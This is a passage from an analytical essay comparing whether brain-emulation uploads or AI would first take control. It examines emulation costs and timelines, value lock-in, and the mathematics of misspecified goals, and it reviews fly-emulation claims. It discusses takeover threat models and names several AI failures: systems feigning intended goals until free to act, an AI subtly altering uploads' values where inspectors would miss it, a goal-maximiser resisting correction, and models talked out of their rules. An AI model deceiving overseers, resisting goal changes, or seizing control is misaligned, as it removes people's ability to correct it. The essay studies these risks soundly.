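An upload could take control first only if emulation overtook AI, which looks unlikely on the usual forecasts. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, gave optimistic estimates in an essay for Asimov Press. If researchers first succeed with a fly or a young fish, which he thinks could take three to eight years, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. The first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He said the human estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten in cost and by 20 to 50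 years in timing, so a human emulation might not arrive until the end of the century.

The cost of an upload depends heavily on the cost of mapping the brain. For small animals such as flies, researchers now spend about $100 per neuron. In mice, whose neurons have far more branches, checking the computer's tracing costs about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, a human map would cost $86 trillion. Mapping a human brain for roughly $1 billion would require a price of one cent per neuron.

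Schons expects AI to do nearly all the checking soon. But his extrapolation from mouse to human, at current prices for microscopes and storage, gives about $100 billion for the first human map alone. His estimate of tens of billions for the whole emulation therefore requires other costs to fall far too.

Experts also disagree about how long it will take to map the whole mouse brain. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years, but Schons sees a way to do it in about five. A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it describes the report that Schons led, so it isn't independent support.

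All these dates assume that the field stays small. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), everyone who works specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room. Spending on the scale of the AI industry's might bring the dates forward. Schons doubts that AI would help as much as people expect, because the work involves long chains of physical steps on living and dead tissue. Chalmers was more cautious and allowed about three centuries for a full emulation with a body and surroundings.

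Schons's late-2040s estimate is for emulating a generic human brain. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many people, so they wouldn't have any particular person's memories or character. A transcending upload would require a further advance, which he considers much more speculative.

### How soon after AI?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* discusses how long it would take to emulate a human brain if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrived tomorrow. AI could do the thinking and data analysis very quickly, but some laboratory work would still take months. The author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

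| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Grow neurons in the laboratory and work out the brain's update rules | 3–12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |
| Total | 7–20 months |

The steps must happen roughly in order, because testing a mouse emulation is of little use until researchers know how its neurons learn. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want at least one batch to find the learning rules and another to check them. The memo's estimate is about six months if nearly everything works the first time, but more realistically over a year.

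Even a year may be optimistic. A one-year scan of a human brain would need about 16,000 microscopes, and a three-month scan would need four times as many. Those figures assume that engineers can combine the best method of preparing tissue with much faster microscopes. With the microscopes that researchers now use for that method, a one-year scan would need 900,000. The schedule also omits years of observation to see whether an emulated person's character stays the same.

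However, a superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of. The memo argues that this is doubtful because any method would have to extract a vast amount of detail from deep inside the brain, but it admits to not examining the alternatives closely. The estimate of how fast the work could go also assumes that someone makes it a priority, which an AI that had taken control might never do.

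### What an emulation would need to run

The same memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class AI chips. A simple program would need many more, because it would update each of the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. The arithmetic alone would take around 200,000 chips, and moving the data fast enough would take at least twice as many.

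Most of that work is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, the simulation becomes 10 to 50 times more efficient. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips still have to store the state of every synapse.

The memo puts that state at 3 to 5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing it would take roughly 37,000 to 62,000 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 therefore works only if programmers can compress the data to about half the smaller amount. Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but for a brain made of the simplest possible model neurons, whereas the memo assumes more detailed ones that can learn. The two figures probably match by coincidence, and the real number could be several times higher or lower.

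Even the low figure of 20,000 chips per upload puts uploads at a great disadvantage. At $2 per chip per hour, one upload would cost $40,000 an hour, while an experienced human professional costs about $200. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If 1% of the world's AI chips ran emulations at the end of 2027, they would support about 50. So small a group could still matter if people trusted it with important decisions, but it could hardly outwork or overpower millions of AI systems.

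AI might later make uploads cheaper by simplifying brain models, but by then AI itself would presumably have improved too. So if a single successor takes control in the next few decades, it will probably be an AI. The main exception is a long, well-enforced ban on advanced AI, which might give emulation time to catch up. The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by only a little more than a week.

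### If an AI makes the uploads

If AI comes first, people who want to be uploaded will probably depend on AI to do it. AI would trace the neurons, work out the update rules, fill gaps in the data and design the tests. The quality of the copies would depend on the AI's goals.

People couldn't check such work by hand. Experts who corrected a computer's tracing of a small piece of human brain spent about three and a half hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 million people. Inspectors could check a random sample of neurons, which would reveal careless tracing but would be much less likely to reveal a small, deliberate change to the circuits that make someone suspicious of authority.

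The AI wouldn't need to be malicious. Suppose its developers had rewarded it for producing uploads whose families recognised them. It might concentrate on speech and manner, which families notice, and neglect whatever makes a person keep a promise when nobody is looking.

This weakens the case for uploading people first to avoid dangerous AI. Anyone who could build an AI trustworthy enough to copy people faithfully would already have solved much of the problem that uploads were meant to solve. Uploading might still be worthwhile for people who want longer lives or want human minds to stay competitive with machines. A middle course would be to use AI tools that each do one job, such as tracing neurons, and have separate teams check the results. But the memo predicts that working out the update rules will require AI close to human level, so the tools might not stay this limited for long.

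### What could make control permanent

A successor that took control might not keep it for ever. Past dictators have grown old, quarrelled with their heirs or lost wars. Lock-in requires a successor to avoid all three, and digital minds could avoid the first two, because they needn't age and a ruler that copies itself needn't hand power to an heir with different ideas.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values without loss, and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years or longer. Such an institution would need enough power to defend itself, which it might get if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Several governments could therefore create lock-in by treaty, without one mind defeating everybody else.

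Preserving the values is the easier part, because computers can correct errors in stored information. Suppose an institution keeps seven copies of its goals, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of an error in a particular line before the next check. If the errors are independent, the chance that four or more copies are wrong is about one in 30 billion. Otherwise, the institution can restore the damaged copies from the others.

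Words can survive while their meaning changes, though, as happens when judges reinterpret old constitutions. If the institution's founder were an AI or upload, the institution could store an unchanged copy and start it up whenever a dispute arose, to ask what the founder had meant. The copy might have no useful opinion about a situation a million years later, but it would still have the founder's original memories and values. Storing it would also preserve any faults, so a badly made upload could fix its mistaken values in place too.

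Outside threats are harder to plan for. An institution would need a yearly risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No human institution has come close. A worldwide power with no rivals, obedient machines in place of soldiers and backups on many planets might reach that level, but nobody can test the claim in advance. A lock-in that lasted only a thousand years would still be a disaster for everyone under it.

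Lock-in also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Slow progress would give more people a chance to object, but a government or group of companies could still use AI to entrench itself over several decades. Even if Thorstad is right about growth, humanity could still lose control of its future.

### What would settle the question

Better data from AI developers would help most with estimating the speed of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The case for a fast loop would be much stronger if progress kept accelerating and the return per index point stayed above 15% for several years while growth in computing power slowed. If the return levelled off near 9% even as AI did nearly all the coding,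 Thorstad's bottlenecks would be the better explanation.

Observers trying to judge whether one developer could win outright would have to track the gap between the leader and its rivals in months as well as in test scores. If progress sped up, a gap that stayed at a few months would give the leader a growing advantage. A takeover would be less likely if gains in AI research didn't carry over to business, diplomacy or engineering, however fast the research went.

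The order of arrival would be in doubt if AI progress stalled for a decade, or if governments imposed a lasting halt on it, while work on emulation continued. An early sign would be a fly or fish emulation that learned as the animal does and behaved like one particular animal. Schons's dates would put the first good fly and fish emulations between about 2029 and 2034. A mouse emulation that kept its original's habits for months, at a small fraction of today's cost per neuron, would be a much stronger sign. If AI systems can run a neuroscience laboratory by themselves before either kind of emulation appears, they will almost certainly produce the first human upload.

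## How far can a successor's values differ before the future is lost?

No AI or upload will value exactly the same things as humans in the same proportions. But humans also differ from one another in this way, so a successor's values would only have to be close enough to human ones. How close depends partly on how separate goods combine into the value of a whole future.

### Adding and multiplying

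Suppose ten things, such as love, knowledge and freedom, make a future worth having, and we can score each from 0 to 100%. We could rate the future by averaging the scores, which assumes that the values of these goods add up, or by multiplying them.

| What happens to the ten goods | If they add up | If they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Each reaches 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Each reaches 90% | 90% | 35% |
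| Nine are complete and one reaches 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Nine are complete and one is missing | 90% | 0 |

If the value of a future is the sum of its goods, a successor could lack a whole human value and still produce a very good future. If it is their product, ten shortfalls of 10% each reduce the total by nearly two-thirds, and one complete omission reduces it to zero, as in Yudkowsky's example of the mind that never gets bored.

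Neither adding values nor multiplying them fits every case. The values of a concert and a good dinner mostly add, because you can still enjoy the food if the band cancels. But the number of people in a future and the happiness of each are more like factors to be multiplied, since a trillion people with no happiness have none in total. Consciousness is probably a factor in the value of nearly everything else, which a taste for music probably isn't. A successor that lost the taste for music would therefore do far less damage than one that lost consciousness, although each has lost one item from the list.

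Multiplying also requires deciding what a score of zero means. Zero for freedom would have to mean so little freedom that nothing else in the future was worth anything. Few people would say that about the life of a prisoner who has friends and books, so real losses may rarely reach zero.

### What happens to a good that nobody mentions

A successor might neglect something people care about because its goal doesn't include it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when this does harm. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that covers only some of these features, and the robot pursues that goal as far as it can.

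If the robot ever finishes, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could cut one slightly and use the resources to increase a feature that counts.

This isn't necessarily bad for the person, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem covers the cases where they don't. It applies when a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, which typically happens when each further gain is worth less or takes more to achieve than the one before. If an omitted feature can also fall low enough, the robot will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level.

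A small budget shows how this works. Suppose people care about factory output and a clean environment, and each extra unit of output costs one unit of environment, so the two always total 100. The environment's score can fall below zero, which means that pollution is making people ill. The value to people is

20 × √output + environment,

so output matters less and less as it grows. Somebody tells a machine to maximise output and doesn't mention the environment.

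| Output | Environment | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 175 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 400 | −300 | 100 |
| 900 | −800 | −200 |
| 1,600 | −1,500 | −700 |

The machine helps at first and then does more and more harm. Here the values of the two goods are added together, so a goal that leaves something out can be disastrous even if those values aren't multiplied.

Changing any of several conditions prevents the disaster. If the environment can't fall below zero, the machine has to stop at an output of 100, which happens to be the best possible result. If each unit of output is always worth 2, the last row is worth 3,200 − 1,500 = 1,700 and people keep gaining. If output doesn't use up the environment, more output does no harm.

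How bad a feature of the future can get is especially important for human values. The worst that can happen to music is that there is none, so if a successor ignored it, we would lose only what music was worth, unless goods multiply together, so that losing one also reduces the value of the others. Ignoring bodily health could leave bodies in agony, which is much worse than the mere absence of health's benefits.

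Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a company that ranks posts for its users. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but its goal covers only the first two. The total value across all four rises for a while and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two features the company picks.

In that example, the squares of the four scores can total at most 100. The best arrangement gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. If no score can go below zero, a system that ignores two of the four features the company cares about gives the other two about 7.1 each. The total is then 14.1, which is still 71% of the possible value. The losses are unlimited only if the omitted features can keep getting worse.

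They also describe two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every omitted feature as it found it, so that any gain measured by its goal is a real gain. This is hard because nobody has a full list of the omitted features. In the factory example, it would also stop the robot from doing anything, since more output always does some environmental damage.

The other remedy is for people to keep updating the goal, adding the environment once it starts to deteriorate. This works if the robot wastes nothing it takes from the omitted features, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and allows the updates. A superintelligence might change the world too fast, and Bostrom's paperclip maker would resist any change to its goal.

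### A standard that even a utopia might fail

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that the future could lose most of its possible value even if decent people stayed in charge. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best one humanity could realistically achieve, with extinction counting as zero. They use gambles to compare futures. If a coin flip between the best future and extinction is better than the certainty of some other future, that future is worth less than half as much as the best.

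They test this standard on a future they call "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion very happy people live on Earth or beyond it. People can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended and nature has recovered.

Even this future might contain an enormous mistake. Its people might own conscious software and treat it much worse than they should. If they gave it the vote instead, it could soon outnumber them and take over. They might fill their cities with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be excellent if only experience matters but close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too. Whichever policy they choose will be a catastrophe according to some serious moral view.

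Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger by scoring a future on several independent factors and multiplying the scores. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that.

Treating the five factors as independent makes good futures much rarer in this model. But a society wise enough to treat software well might also be wise about other things. If all five factors rose and fell together, the chance of reaching half of 0.48 would be about 25% instead of 1.5%.

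The rest of their case, which doesn't rely on multiplication, starts from moral views on which twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views a perfect civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. To get close to the full amount, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the best way, because the best experiences may be far better than good ones.

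On other views, there is a limit to how much good the future can contain. Many of these views are just as demanding, because they count good and bad things separately. A civilisation spread across the galaxies could reach the limit for good things and still contain a solar system's worth of misery. That misery could cancel out much of the good, even though it was a tiny fraction of the whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow group of views on which a mostly great future is easy to reach, and they think those views have serious problems.

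Their conclusion is about how a future compares with the best one. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value need not be barren. Our own world without its suffering might be such a future. Yudkowsky's future in which a single experience is repeated is much worse than common-sense utopia, although both might score close to zero on this scale.

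Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that, uncomfortably, their view implies we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has a reason to doubt their measure of a future's value, or at least to doubt that falling short by that measure means losing what humans value.

### Sharing the future with people who disagree

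In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought warns against relying on everyone coming to agree on where such a small target is. People agree about health and wealth today largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Two people who walk in different directions from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after 100 miles. Uploads that can redesign themselves could move further from their starting values than anyone has so far.

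The essay is more hopeful about trade. Suppose one group wants common-sense utopia and another wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Groups can also sometimes share the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others only wisdom, they could create minds that are both blissful and wise.

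A successor with strange values might do little damage if it had to bargain with others, because they could bargain to protect the things it didn't care about. If it ruled alone, nobody could do this, and it would do much more damage.

Trade works badly between groups that each want to use every galaxy in their own very specific way. Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over some resources. If people carried out even a few such threats on a large scale, the suffering could outweigh much of the good trade had achieved.

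MacAskill had thought that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Some of these arguments led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and he then settled on between 5% and 10%.

### Small errors and missing parts

The two-person examples suggest that "human values" covers a wide range. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses this to argue against the claim that a slightly misaligned AI would be a disaster. People would probably still differ after long reflection, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to another human.

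She also objects to the argument that human values are fragile because removing one of them ruins the result. By that standard human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave it out. She thinks someone writing down human values from memory might likewise forget boredom, while a system that learned them from many examples would be more likely to get the proportions slightly wrong.

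The factory example shows how much this matters. Suppose the machine does care about the environment, but gives it less weight than people do.

| Weight the machine gives the environment | Output it chooses | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the right weight | 100 | 200 |
| 80% | 156 | 194 |
| 50% | 400 | 100 |
| 10% | 10,000 | −7,900 |

With an error of a fifth, people lose only 3% of the value, so Grace is right that a small error can be very different from an omission. But there is no sharp line between them, because the result is still horrific if a machine includes the environment but gives it only a tenth of its proper weight.

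Scattered gaps in the scan used to make an upload might only weaken a value, while missing a type of chemical signal might remove one. An upload whose values were only weakened would probably still be within the range of ordinary human differences.

The comparison with faces has a weakness. A face generator produces typical faces, but a superintelligence would search for whatever future scored highest by its own standards. That future might be unlike anything in the training examples, and the machine's learned model of what people want could be badly wrong there.

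Grace herself raises another difficulty, which is that training might produce a system that has quite different goals and pretends to have the intended ones until it is free to act. Its values could then be almost anything, however good its answers were in training. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Jenner and Treutlein expect current alignment methods to be insufficient.

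Her standard also differs from that of Moorhouse and MacAskill. She doubts that slightly misjudging the importance of satisfaction compared with joy could be a moral disaster. On the most demanding views it could be, because the whole cosmos would then contain the second-best kind of experience. But people who accept those views should also worry about being ruled by almost any other human, because that could be a moral disaster too.

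### Knowing what people value

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already solved part of the problem. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. He cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Soares had described a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and had called it fairly realistic for a fictional picture of AI.

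Barnett argued that MIRI had thought it would be hard both to produce a usable standard for judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and to make a machine care about that standard. He thought MIRI should be somewhat more optimistic because developers would soon be able to get the standard by asking a model whether an outcome was good. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence not to understand them.

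Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because people have to build all of it into the machine's goals, and they have no reliable way to set those goals at all. Another reply compared asking GPT-4 what is good to calling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. The instruction is short and the answer might be sensible, but that wouldn't make a powerful machine act on the answer.

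A defender of Barnett's view objected that a person on the phone would be slower than the machine and wouldn't understand the situation, while a language model could be part of the machine's own thinking and have access to everything the machine knew. This would help a machine that wanted advice about human values, but it wouldn't make an indifferent machine want that advice.

Barnett seems to be right that people no longer have to write out human values by hand, which removes one way of leaving something out by accident. The remaining disagreement is about motivation. Some commenters doubted that anyone knew enough to say that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences without having any of its own. One thought that current models do care about people's preferences but might stop caring in new situations or when pursuing a goal much more intensely. That commenter was less hopeful because users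 had been able to talk the models out of their rules.

### What today's conduct shows about a superintelligence

Good behaviour by present AI systems is evidence about what training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares think training easily produces only strange, unintended preferences, so they should find it surprising if systems stayed honest and considerate in situations their developers had never trained them for. Their view is supported by systems that break their rules in response to cleverly worded requests, and by experiments in which small changes to a network broadly alter its behaviour.

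Neither kind of evidence directly shows what a superintelligence would do. In the factory example, the machine makes people better off all the way from an output of 25 to 100. Testers who stopped there would conclude that its goal was good. They would see the problem only if they gave the machine enough power to go further, and by then they might not be able to stop it.

Bostrom warned that a badly motivated system might behave well only while it was weak. Even with a well-motivated system, developers would have to train it much more to make it superintelligent, and that training could change its goals.

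Bad behaviour is no easier to interpret. A weak system might cause harm because it misunderstood the situation, a mistake a more capable one might avoid. But if the harm came from the system's goals, greater ability would make things worse.

More useful tests would make systems choose between things that people value, in situations very different from their training and where the systems had good reason to think that nobody was checking. Developers could repeat the tests on each more capable system. If the weight a system gave to honesty or to other people's suffering stayed about right as its abilities grew, Grace's view would look stronger. If one of those weights kept shrinking towards zero, that would be a warning even if the system still seemed to behave well.

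## How accurate must an emulation be to keep a person's values?

Uploading avoids the problem of giving each value the right weight only if the copy is accurate enough. Nobody knows how accurate it must be, and there may be no single threshold, since a copy might leave out most of a brain's chemistry without losing the person's values, yet lose them through one other small omission.

### Eleven levels of detail

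In 2007 a group of experts met in Oxford to discuss how much of a brain an emulation has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom published the eleven-level scale the group used. Level 1 describes what the mind does and ignores the brain's parts. Level 4 includes each neuron, its connections and when it fires. Level 5 adds the electrical state of the cell membrane, level 6 the concentrations of chemical messengers, and level 7 proteins and the activity of genes. Level 11 goes down to quantum physics.

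In an informal poll, most of the group thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two people were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who had introduced the scale, thought capturing a specific individual would take at least level 4, while others put the minimum at level 5.

Any answer short of level 11 relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation", meaning that small-scale events affect larger ones only in ways a simpler description can capture. Computers have this property, so a program can imitate an old games console without modelling the currents in its wires. Turbulent water doesn't, because tiny eddies can change the whole flow. If brains lack it too, nobody will be able to emulate one at any practical level of detail.

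The roadmap also defines emulation mathematically. A brain in state *x*, receiving input *I*, moves to its next state by some rule *f*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)).

An emulation has to follow the same rule *f* as the brain, not just produce the same outputs. Even then, the two would soon behave differently, because networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, and even tiny differences grow in a chaotic system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's random noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original might have behaved.

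Random noise in a woman's brain might decide whether she orders fish or pasta, but presumably not whether she steals from a friend. An upload could therefore choose a different dinner than she would have and still have her values.

Small errors in a copy can add up to a large change if they all point the same way. Suppose each of 10,000 experiences changes her by a random amount of typical size 1, up or down. These changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about √10,000 = 100. If the copy has a steady bias of only 0.1 per experience, that bias adds up to 1,000, ten times the typical total from the random changes.

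The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, later complained that the document wasn't really a roadmap. In MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he said it dealt almost entirely with collecting data on structure and neglected "system identification", the problem of working out what an unknown component does. A picture of a synapse shows how big it is, but somebody still has to learn how a synapse of that size behaves. Koene thought nobody could say which level of detail is enough until they had done that.

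### What would count as an emulation?

Sandberg and Bostrom's two standards, typical human behaviour and a match with one individual, are the fourth and fifth levels on a longer scale of success. At the third level, a model only has to produce recognisable brain activity, such as sleep or waking. The fourth also requires it to learn as well as a human. At the fifth, its activity is more like that of one particular brain than of any other, and it keeps most of that person's memories and skills.

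Even the fifth level doesn't mention values, and it is easier to meet than it looks. A copy of Anna that remembered her whole life but had lost her conscience might still qualify, because it might be more like Anna than like anyone else alive.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) summarises less demanding requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". It must cover nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome, include different types of cell, use at least a simple model of each neuron, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. Learning isn't required, so a model whose connections never changed could qualify. The requirements also leave out the chemicals that alter mood and motivation.

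Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for calling a brain model an emulation, but they don't claim that a model meeting it would be accurate. They treat faithfulness as something to measure separately. They grade models on how long the models can learn for, from seconds to years, and on how much of a personality they show, from none to a complete profile. An upload would need to score near the top on both to keep a person's values, and no brain model so far scores highly on everything they grade.

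### The fly that was or wasn't uploaded

Work on fruit flies is the closest anyone has come to testing these ideas on a whole brain. In October 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

In the same month, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned the map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, and the total slowly decays. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the total resets. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of the signal, and the chemical that the sending neuron probably uses determines whether the signal excites or inhibits. With only these rules, the model reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming. For example, activating its sugar-sensing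 neurons also activated neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts.

The fly that Eon Systems announced in March 2026 consists of this model connected to a simulated body with 87 joints, which other researchers had built. The company described the result in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program repeats four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the fly's antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
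2. The brain model works out how activity spreads through the connectome over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Andregg claimed 91% "behavior accuracy" for it but didn't explain in his post how that was measured.

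Neuroscientists objected that the brain model produced very little of the behavior viewers saw. Its instruction to walk went to a separate controller that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands to a fly's body, but Eon used only a few and manually set how strongly each affected movement. The activity shown in the visual system looked impressive but had almost no effect on what the simulated fly did.

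Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a random number generator connected to the same body could also have looked like a fly. On this view, reaching the food doesn't show that the model is an emulation, because the test is whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. The foundation would also ask whether the model has a real fly's inner compass and whether it has the memories of the individual fly that was scanned, since without those memories it is a model of flies in general.

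Eon described most of these limitations in its own technical account, published two days after Andregg's announcement. It added that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Andregg had also said that the fly couldn't form long-term memories. He told The Verge that he doesn't think of uploading as "a binary concept", and that it has different levels.

He is right that accuracy comes in degrees. But if any model based on a connectome counts as a partial upload, Shiu and colleagues had already partially uploaded a fly in 2024, and hardly anyone described their work that way. The word also matters more for humans, because a patient told that she would be "partially uploaded" would want to know what would be left out. Eon says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is, which could help if it covers what an animal wants as well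 as what it does.

The brain model in Eon's fly comes surprisingly close to meeting the minimal 2025 standard for an emulation. It has nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a simple model of each neuron and the right timescale. Its main shortcoming is that it barely distinguishes between types of cell. A model can therefore almost qualify as an emulation even if it cannot learn that a smell means danger.

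A newer map has filled one of the gaps by covering the whole central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord that controls the legs. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within weeks, people had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind the videos and concluded that most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly playing Beat Saber had trained on a single piece of music and couldn't play any other, because it made little use of what it saw.

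Work on the worm *C. elegans*, an even simpler animal than the fly, also suggests that wiring isn't enough. Researchers have had a connectome of its roughly 300 neurons since 1986, but Davy Deng points out in McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that they still haven't managed to emulate its brain activity. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings from the whole animal as it behaves. Andregg is more hopeful and thinks the fly shows how much the wiring alone can do. The two views are compatible, since wiring may be enough to produce a reflex but not a preference.

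### How a brain changes, from milliseconds to weeks

A brain's update rules work at very different speeds.

| Timescale | What changes | What a copy without it might get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A neuron adds up its inputs and fires | Almost everything, at once |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | A synapse that has just been busy becomes briefly stronger or weaker | Rhythm, attention, holding a phone number in mind |
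| Seconds to minutes | Synapses strengthen or weaken according to which neuron fired first, and chemicals such as dopamine affect whether the change lasts | Learning from reward and disappointment |
| Hours | Cells make new proteins that fix some of these changes in place | Remembering today's events tomorrow |
| Days to weeks | Neurons adjust their overall sensitivity, grow synapses and remove others | Settled habits, mood, recovery from stress |

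Eon's emulated fly includes what the first row lists and little else. In a human emulation, errors in the rows for slower processes wouldn't affect its first answers about right and wrong. They would show up only later, in what it came to want.

A simple model of learning shows how. Suppose someone makes small bets that win £1 or lose £1 with equal chances. After each bet, she adjusts the value *V* she puts on betting by a fraction of the gap between the result *r* and what she expected:

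*V* ← *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*).

If *a* is the same for wins and losses, *V* stays near zero on average, so she is indifferent to betting. Now suppose her upload has *a* = 0.02 for wins but only 0.01 for losses. On average, *V* settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

0.02 × (1 − *V*) = 0.01 × (1 + *V*), so *V* = ⅓.

The upload starts out as indifferent to the bets as she was. It values each further bet at about 5p after ten bets, about 26p after 100, and eventually 33p, although it is no more likely to win. It has come to like the bets, even though its arithmetic is perfect and it could explain that they are fair.

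The slow rules are also the hardest to observe. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings from large numbers of neurons last minutes or hours, at most a hundredth of the animal's life. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals that modify how neurons respond. A builder might therefore have excellent data on how a brain reacts but hardly any on how it changes over a month.

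### When human brains lose part of what they cared about

Doctors have seen many people whose values changed while most of their other abilities survived. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six patients who had damage on both sides of the lower front of the brain with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 who had none. All 30 judged moral dilemmas, including some in which the only way to save several people is to do something horrible to one, such as smothering a baby whose crying would give away a hiding place.

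The six patients were much more willing to approve of the horrible act, though they gave ordinary answers to other kinds of dilemma and their general intelligence was intact. An upload with the same change in judgment would not have kept the original person's values, even if some philosophers would say the patients gave the better answers. The evidence is limited because the sample was very small and the patients only judged stories.

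Evidence from dementia suggests that memory and conduct do not always decline together. In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) searched the records of 2,397 patients at an American clinic. Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory first, while the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia affects character and social feeling. Criminal behaviour, such as theft or traffic offences, appeared in the records of about 8% of the 545 Alzheimer's patients and 37% of the 171 with the behavioural form. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere because the study relied on one clinic's past notes. Still, quizzing an upload about its past might not reveal whether it had kept the person's values, since criminal behaviour was much less common in the disease that usually affects memory first.

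These diseases destroy much more tissue than a decent scan would lose. Drugs are a closer comparison because they leave the brain's wiring intact. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors. Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and eating. They found at least one of these in 17% of the patients taking an agonist and 7% of the others.

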